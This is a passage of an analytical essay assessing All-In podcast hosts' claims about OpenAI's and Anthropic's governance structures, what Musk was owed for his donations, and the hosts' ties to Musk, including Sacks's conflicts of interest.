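OpenAI had a reason for leaving Altman without shares. Its 2019 rules limited financial stakes on the board, and a chief executive without one could be trusted more easily to put the mission first. The hosts did not discuss this. Their objection still has force because the arrangement works only if the board knows about his outside interests, and it did not know about his interest in the fund.

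### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also an unusual company, but it avoided OpenAI's biggest source of trouble by having shareholders from the beginning. It had no charity to convert, no donors who could say it had misused their gifts, and no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its investors knew they were buying into a public benefit corporation.

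Anthropic's structure is novel because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. When the company filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it added strong founder control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. A single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of the trust's directors.

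Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so without losing control because the special share carries the votes whatever else they own. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

| | OpenAI in November 2023 | Anthropic after going public |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A charity that later created a business | A company with shareholders |
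| Who chooses the board | The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors | The trust elects a majority |
| Formal power of the chief executive and founders | Seats on the board, but no controlling vote | 50.1% of most other votes, held jointly by seven founders |
| Investors' power over the board | None | Very little |

On paper, Anthropic's trust could elect directors who then dismissed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, much as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Altman's supporters had to threaten to destroy the company to get their way, whereas Anthropic's insiders would have a vote. That should make a crisis less chaotic, but it also weakens the trust as a check on the founders. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but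 not an AI safety body. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who would get to say no when commercial pressure and the company's stated mission conflict. The filing suggests that it would usually be the founders.

The All-In hosts have talked about Anthropic often, but seemingly not about any of this. In March 2024, in the same episode as Sacks's rule, they discussed a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude 3 model reproduced the argument of a physicist's thesis. The chapters of the 10 April 2026 episode cover Anthropic's decision to hold back a model, its position in AI coding and its revenue. One heading, "Anthropic ripping, OpenAI reeling", compares the two companies' business momentum. On 19 June the hosts discussed the ban on Anthropic's Fable model, and on 14 August the company's expected valuation and listing date. In October they questioned the figures in its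 investor presentation and the price buyers would have to pay, according to *The All-In Podcast Flags Red Flags in Anthropic's IPO* (Lange, 2026).

None of these episodes has a chapter on Anthropic's governance, and no host is known to have compared Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's. They may have mentioned it in passing, since a chapter list would not show a brief remark. But Sacks does not seem to have applied his rule to Anthropic, the company that would test it best.

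### How the rule fares

Investors have not stayed away from odd structures, so the rule is wrong if it means that they will. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, when it still had its capped-profit subsidiary. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from its public offering and a private sale alongside it. The shares sold for $83 in the offering and closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so buyers were not demanding much of a discount for having almost no say in the company.

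OpenAI and Anthropic are at the centre of an investment boom, so they are a poor guide to the terms investors would accept from an ordinary founder. Investors may have accepted these terms because they badly wanted a stake in a leading AI company. OpenAI even warned them in its partnership agreement that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. Sacks asked his co-hosts whether the investors in the $86 billion round had considered the legal risk. One of them doubted it, because the usual accountants' reports don't cover the risk that a court will unwind the structure. By October 2024 investors were more careful and insisted on the right to get their money back if OpenAI failed to convert.

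OpenAI's record supports Sacks's claim about legal trouble. Its structure contributed to the board crisis, two state reviews and a lawsuit that is still on appeal. Anthropic's structure has so far led to nothing comparable, which suggests that novelty alone did not cause OpenAI's problems. OpenAI took donations for one purpose, later sold investors a share in something else, and then had to renegotiate the arrangement while the business was growing enormously. Anthropic told its investors about the trust before they bought shares in the public offering. Both cases better fit a narrower rule that founders should settle who controls the company, and for what purpose, before they take other people's money.

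Even that rule has not had a hard test at Anthropic, where the trust and the founders have not fought in public. Sacks's advice would also have a drawback he didn't account for. In an ordinary company the shareholders choose the board, and both OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual structures because they did not want shareholders to have final control over powerful AI. OpenAI has since followed half of his advice by adopting ordinary shares, but a nonprofit board still appoints the company's directors, the arrangement he blamed for November 2023.

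## What Musk was owed, and the hosts' ties to him

Sacks also thought that OpenAI had to settle with Musk before it changed its structure again. On All-In in September 2024, he argued that Musk had given his money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a charity, and that OpenAI had to "make things right" with Musk if it was now going to become a company that made other people rich.

In March 2024, one of the hosts reminded the others of a proposal, made on All-In after Altman's firing, to turn OpenAI into an ordinary for-profit company and give Musk and Altman their equity. Musk himself was complaining about a broken promise and was not asking for equity; the hosts turned his complaint into a claim for shares. As Calacanis summarised the first lawsuit, Musk wanted OpenAI to publish its models and its shareholders to get no financial benefit. Musk had also said he would drop the case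 if OpenAI renamed itself ClosedAI, and Sacks thought he meant it.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor to OpenAI, replied that OpenAI had given Musk the chance to invest in the for-profit arm and that Musk had declined. Hoffman was not neutral either, since his charitable foundation was one of that arm's first investors. His reply answers the complaint that others got rich without Musk, because Musk could have joined them. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, because Musk would have had to buy shares at the current price, with no credit for what he had already donated.

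### A donor's claim and an investor's

The bigger problem with the fairness argument is that it treats a gift as an early investment. A shareholder owns part of the company and has a claim to part of its later value, while a donor gets no ownership stake. If the charity misuses the money, the usual remedy is to return it to charitable use. Donors who want more control have to attach conditions when they give. Musk said he had done so, but OpenAI's lawyer told the court that only Musk claimed to have heard the promises, according to The Journal, a podcast that followed the trial.

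Musk sometimes spoke as a disappointed investor and sometimes as a disappointed donor. He testified that he had been "a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup". In a CNBC interview, he compared OpenAI to a group that raises money to save the Amazon rainforest and then becomes a lumber company. A donor to such a group would have a serious grievance, but a share of the timber profits would not remedy it. Musk's final demands fit the comparison, since he asked in April 2026 that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

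Paying Musk in shares would also have been hard. The shares could not simply have come out of the charity's own stake, because the certificate had a rule against private gain. The company could have issued new shares, but that would have diluted every existing owner. If Musk had received 20% of the company this way at the recapitalization, the Foundation's holding would have fallen from 26% to 20.8%. At a valuation of $500 billion, the charity would have lost about $26 billion, nearly 700 times what Musk gave it.

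The charity had raised about $130 million by 2019, about $92 million of it from donors other than Musk. If donations should earn shares when a charity's work becomes valuable, these donors together have a claim more than twice as large as his. Sacks could fairly answer that Musk did much more than donate, because he helped found OpenAI and recruited for it. But that is a reason to pay him as a founder, in which case the size of his donation matters much less.

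Sacks's moral point still has some merit. Many people would think it unfair that employees and later investors became rich from a project while the man who paid for much of its first years got nothing. But the unfairness could be removed either by giving the others less or by giving Musk more, and Musk asked the court only for the first.

### What $50 million would have bought

In March 2024, the hosts tried to work out what Musk would have owned if his donations had been an investment. They were unsure how much he had given. Calacanis had seen figures of $50 million and $75 million, while Sacks said "40 something million". They used $50 million, about a third more than the roughly $38 million in the trial record.

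One host suggested a valuation of $500 million, which he called crazy, and said Musk would then have owned about 10%. Another host thought that was much too high because few investors expected big returns from the field. He said OpenAI would have raised "150 on 50 pre", meaning $150 million from investors at a valuation of $50 million before the investment. A host concluded that Musk would own at least half.

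On those terms, Musk would have owned 25% of the company, not half. The company's value just after the round (its post-money valuation) would have been $200 million: the $50 million it was valued at beforehand plus the $150 million raised. The investors together would have owned 75%, but Musk's $50 million would have been only a third of their money. He would have owned half only if his $50 million had been the entire round.

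Musk would probably also have received founder's shares. On the same terms, the founders and staff would have kept the remaining 25% of the company, and he could have negotiated for part of that. The table shows how much difference founder's shares would make.

| Musk's contribution | Share bought with the money | With half of the founders' and staff's shares as well | With all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
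| $38 million (trial record) | 19% | 31.5% | 44% |
| $50 million (used on air) | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| $75 million (highest figure mentioned on air) | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

"At least half" was a generous guess. By the hosts' own figure, Musk would own half only if he got all the founders' shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever got none, and by the figure from the trial he would fall short even then. A smaller round would have left him with more, though, and he might have insisted on a better price.

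The hosts also agreed that Musk had supplied most of the money. That may be true of the earliest donations, but his $38 million was 29% of what the charity had raised by 2019.

These percentages are also before dilution, which shrinks existing stakes when a company issues new shares. OpenAI later raised many billions of dollars, and by October 2025 Microsoft, employees and other investors held 74% of it. Dilution on that scale would have reduced Musk's stake from 25% to 6.5%, worth about $32 billion, or from 19% to about 5%, worth about $25 billion. This is only a rough guide, because an OpenAI with ordinary shareholders would have raised money on different terms. One of the hosts suggested giving Musk 20% of the company, a stake he valued at $20 billion. At OpenAI's valuation that month, $86 billion, it would have been worth about $17 billion. By this estimate, his dollar amount was reasonable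 but his percentage was too high.

### The shares Musk turned down

Musk answered the ownership question himself when he joined All-In in October 2025. Calacanis told him that $50 million would be "half at least" of a start-up, and supposed that OpenAI must have offered Musk something, perhaps 10% of the company, for his blessing.

Musk agreed that he would probably own half of OpenAI if it were a commercial company, because he had come up with the idea and the name, provided the first three rounds of funding, recruited the critical people and told them everything he knew. He said he could have set it up that way but had chosen to create a nonprofit for the world. He did not say whether OpenAI had ever made him an offer, and nobody asked again.

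If Musk deliberately gave up ownership, it is hard to see why OpenAI would owe him any now. His answer therefore counts against the argument Sacks had made a year earlier, and the trial gave Sacks a further reason to doubt that argument. In All-In's *OpenAI Misses Targets, Codex vs Claude, Elon vs Sam Trial* (2026), released on 1 May during the trial, the hosts discussed the case for about ten minutes, and Sacks said he had learned that Musk had turned down shares in OpenAI.

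This weakens the compensation argument more than Hoffman's reply did. Hoffman described a chance to invest, which would have required more money from Musk. An offer of shares could have recognised what he had already given, and if he refused it, OpenAI cannot fairly be blamed for leaving him with nothing.

Musk's refusal of the shares helps his case because it suggests that he was not suing over money he had missed. Someone who wanted to get rich from OpenAI would probably have taken them. The refusal also fits his testimony, reported in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

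But Musk may have refused shares because he cared more about control than money, so his refusal does not show that he wanted a charity. Before he left OpenAI's board, he asked for a majority stake in a for-profit version of OpenAI and later proposed merging it into Tesla. A minority stake in a company that Altman ran would not have given him control. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, pressed this point for hours in cross-examination, suggesting that Musk worried more about safety when somebody else was in charge. Musk also acknowledged on the stand that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

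Musk's comments about Tesla in the All-In interview support Savitt's interpretation. A few minutes before the discussion of OpenAI, he told the hosts that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before he built an army of robots there. He said this would give him strong influence but still let shareholders fire him if he went insane. He worried that he could not ensure the robots were safe if activists removed him. So at Tesla, a for-profit company, he thought the way to make a dangerous technology safe was to keep himself in power. This makes it harder to believe that he objected to profit as such, though it doesn't prove that he felt the same about OpenAI.

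The hosts also discussed the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which Musk's lawyers used as evidence. Brockman had written in 2017 that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. The entry is good evidence for Sacks's view that Musk had been treated unfairly, since it shows that another founder had the same worry at the time. It is weaker evidence for the legal claim, because Brockman's private misgivings do not establish what conditions, if any, Musk attached to his donations. Brockman testified that the mission had always been his main motivation.

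The hosts were reluctant to predict who would win. Calacanis guessed that the two sides would settle, but the case went to the jury.

The hosts seem to have had little to say about the result. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* covered the dismissal on 18 May. All-In's (2026) topic list for its episode four days later doesn't include the verdict, though somebody may have mentioned it in passing. The longest item, at 26 minutes, was about the plan by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to sell shares to the public. Sacks was absent that week and the investor Gavin Baker took his place, according to Podcast Digest's *SpaceX's $2T Case, Nvidia's Shock Selloff, America Turns on AI*.

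### Sacks's interests

Sacks has known Musk since 2000, when Musk's company X.com merged with the start-up where Sacks worked and the combined business became PayPal. Sacks's venture firm, Craft Ventures, has invested in Musk's companies, including SpaceX and the Boring Company, a tunnelling business. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Sacks and Calacanis both helped him there.

Sacks has told listeners that Musk is a friend. He also began his comments in March 2024 by warning that the last time he discussed a Musk lawsuit on the podcast, the one over Twitter, he "ended up in six hours of deposition". Listeners could tell that he was not a detached observer. But in the 36 minutes the hosts then spent on OpenAI, none of them said whether they owned shares in any of Musk's companies.

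Such shares would matter because Musk competes with OpenAI. A ruling that hindered OpenAI or forced it to publish its models would have helped xAI. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so anyone who kept SpaceX shares now owns part of an OpenAI competitor. But Sacks argued that OpenAI should give Musk shares, which would not have directly benefited Sacks.

In December 2024, Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and crypto. Sacks served as a special government employee, a status that limits government work to 130 days a year but lets people keep their outside jobs. Musk joined the administration with the same status. In 2025, the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers for his work on crypto and on AI.

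At the end of November 2025, The New York Times published an investigation of Sacks that five reporters had worked on for about five months. Calacanis read out its main claims on the podcast the following week, according to the transcript in StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025). The newspaper counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It argued that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit from his government work and had used the job to raise the podcast's profile.

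Sacks called the story a hit piece. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings at a substantial cost to himself. According to his ethics letter, he had sold or started selling more than 99% of the positions that could conflict with his work on AI. He also said that the reporters had found the 449 stakes in his own disclosures, and that career officials at the Office of Government Ethics had reviewed them and concluded he had no conflicts.

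Large sales are real evidence in his favour, and the number of stakes is little guide to their value. His account of the ethics review is less convincing. Officials need a waiver when they still have a financial interest in their work, and it lets them continue because the interest seems too small to affect their judgment, not because they have no conflict. The 99% figure also refers to positions that could conflict with his work on AI, so it does not establish what he owned in Musk's other businesses. In September 2024, when he argued for compensating Musk, he did not yet have the job or any reason to sell.

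Sacks's co-hosts were poor judges of whether he had a conflict of interest. One said he had watched Sacks go to extraordinary lengths to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and Sacks replied that they knew what he had gone through because he had been an investor in some of their funds. They therefore had first-hand knowledge of some of the sales, but also a business relationship with the man they were defending. Perhaps more telling, Sacks said the article might be the only thing Musk and Altman had agreed on all year. If Altman did publicly take Sacks's side, he presumably did not regard Sacks as an agent of Musk.

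Sacks's comments on OpenAI are fairly balanced for a friend of Musk. In March 2024, he thought "stealing" was too strong a word for what OpenAI's employees had done, and said Altman had done a great job as chief executive. In December 2025, he credited Altman with declaring a "code red" over competition to ChatGPT when other chief executives would have avoided the bad publicity. During the trial, he declined to take sides and volunteered the fact about the shares, which undercut his own earlier argument.

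He was less careful about the facts in dispute. In March 2024 he said OpenAI had "clearly" changed in a way inconsistent with the terms of Musk's donations, although he had just told listeners he had not read the filings. It is still undecided whether the donations had any such terms. The friendship may have affected his judgment here, since most of what he knew about the case came from posts on Musk's social network.

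### The other hosts and the interview with Musk

Calacanis is also a friend of Musk's. He was present when Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk describes that quarrel as a reason for founding OpenAI. Calacanis told Musk in the interview that they had been discussing AI and jobs for decades. But he has also known Altman for about 20 years, and in March 2024 he said he loved Altman. He was still the harshest critic of OpenAI among the hosts, and in October 2025, with Musk present, he compared its restructuring to something a Bond villain would do.

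Palihapitiya and Friedberg were less obviously close to Musk in these discussions. Palihapitiya sided with him on tax, but Friedberg defended OpenAI's need for a business, so listeners did hear OpenAI's side in 2024.

When Musk was a guest, the hosts spent almost nine minutes with him on OpenAI and asked no hard questions. Nobody brought up his early attempts to take control of OpenAI, his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets eight months earlier, or how xAI would benefit if he won his lawsuit. Palihapitiya asked whether OpenAI should publish its models, which invited Musk to repeat his case. Friedberg, who had cited Musk's old emails in OpenAI's defence in March 2024, did not mention them, and Sacks seems not to have spoken in that part of the interview.

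Musk has since gained another interest in how OpenAI fares. Anthropic, one of its main competitors, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, Podcast Digest reports in its summary of the 22 May episode. That is $15 billion a year, while the summary puts the combined revenue of SpaceX's three main businesses at $18.6 billion. Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice, according to Summify's *SpaceX's $2T Case, Nvidia's Shock Selloff, America Turns on AI*, so SpaceX needs Anthropic to keep growing and buying. Musk now owns one OpenAI competitor and earns a great deal from another, and both would gain if he won his appeal.
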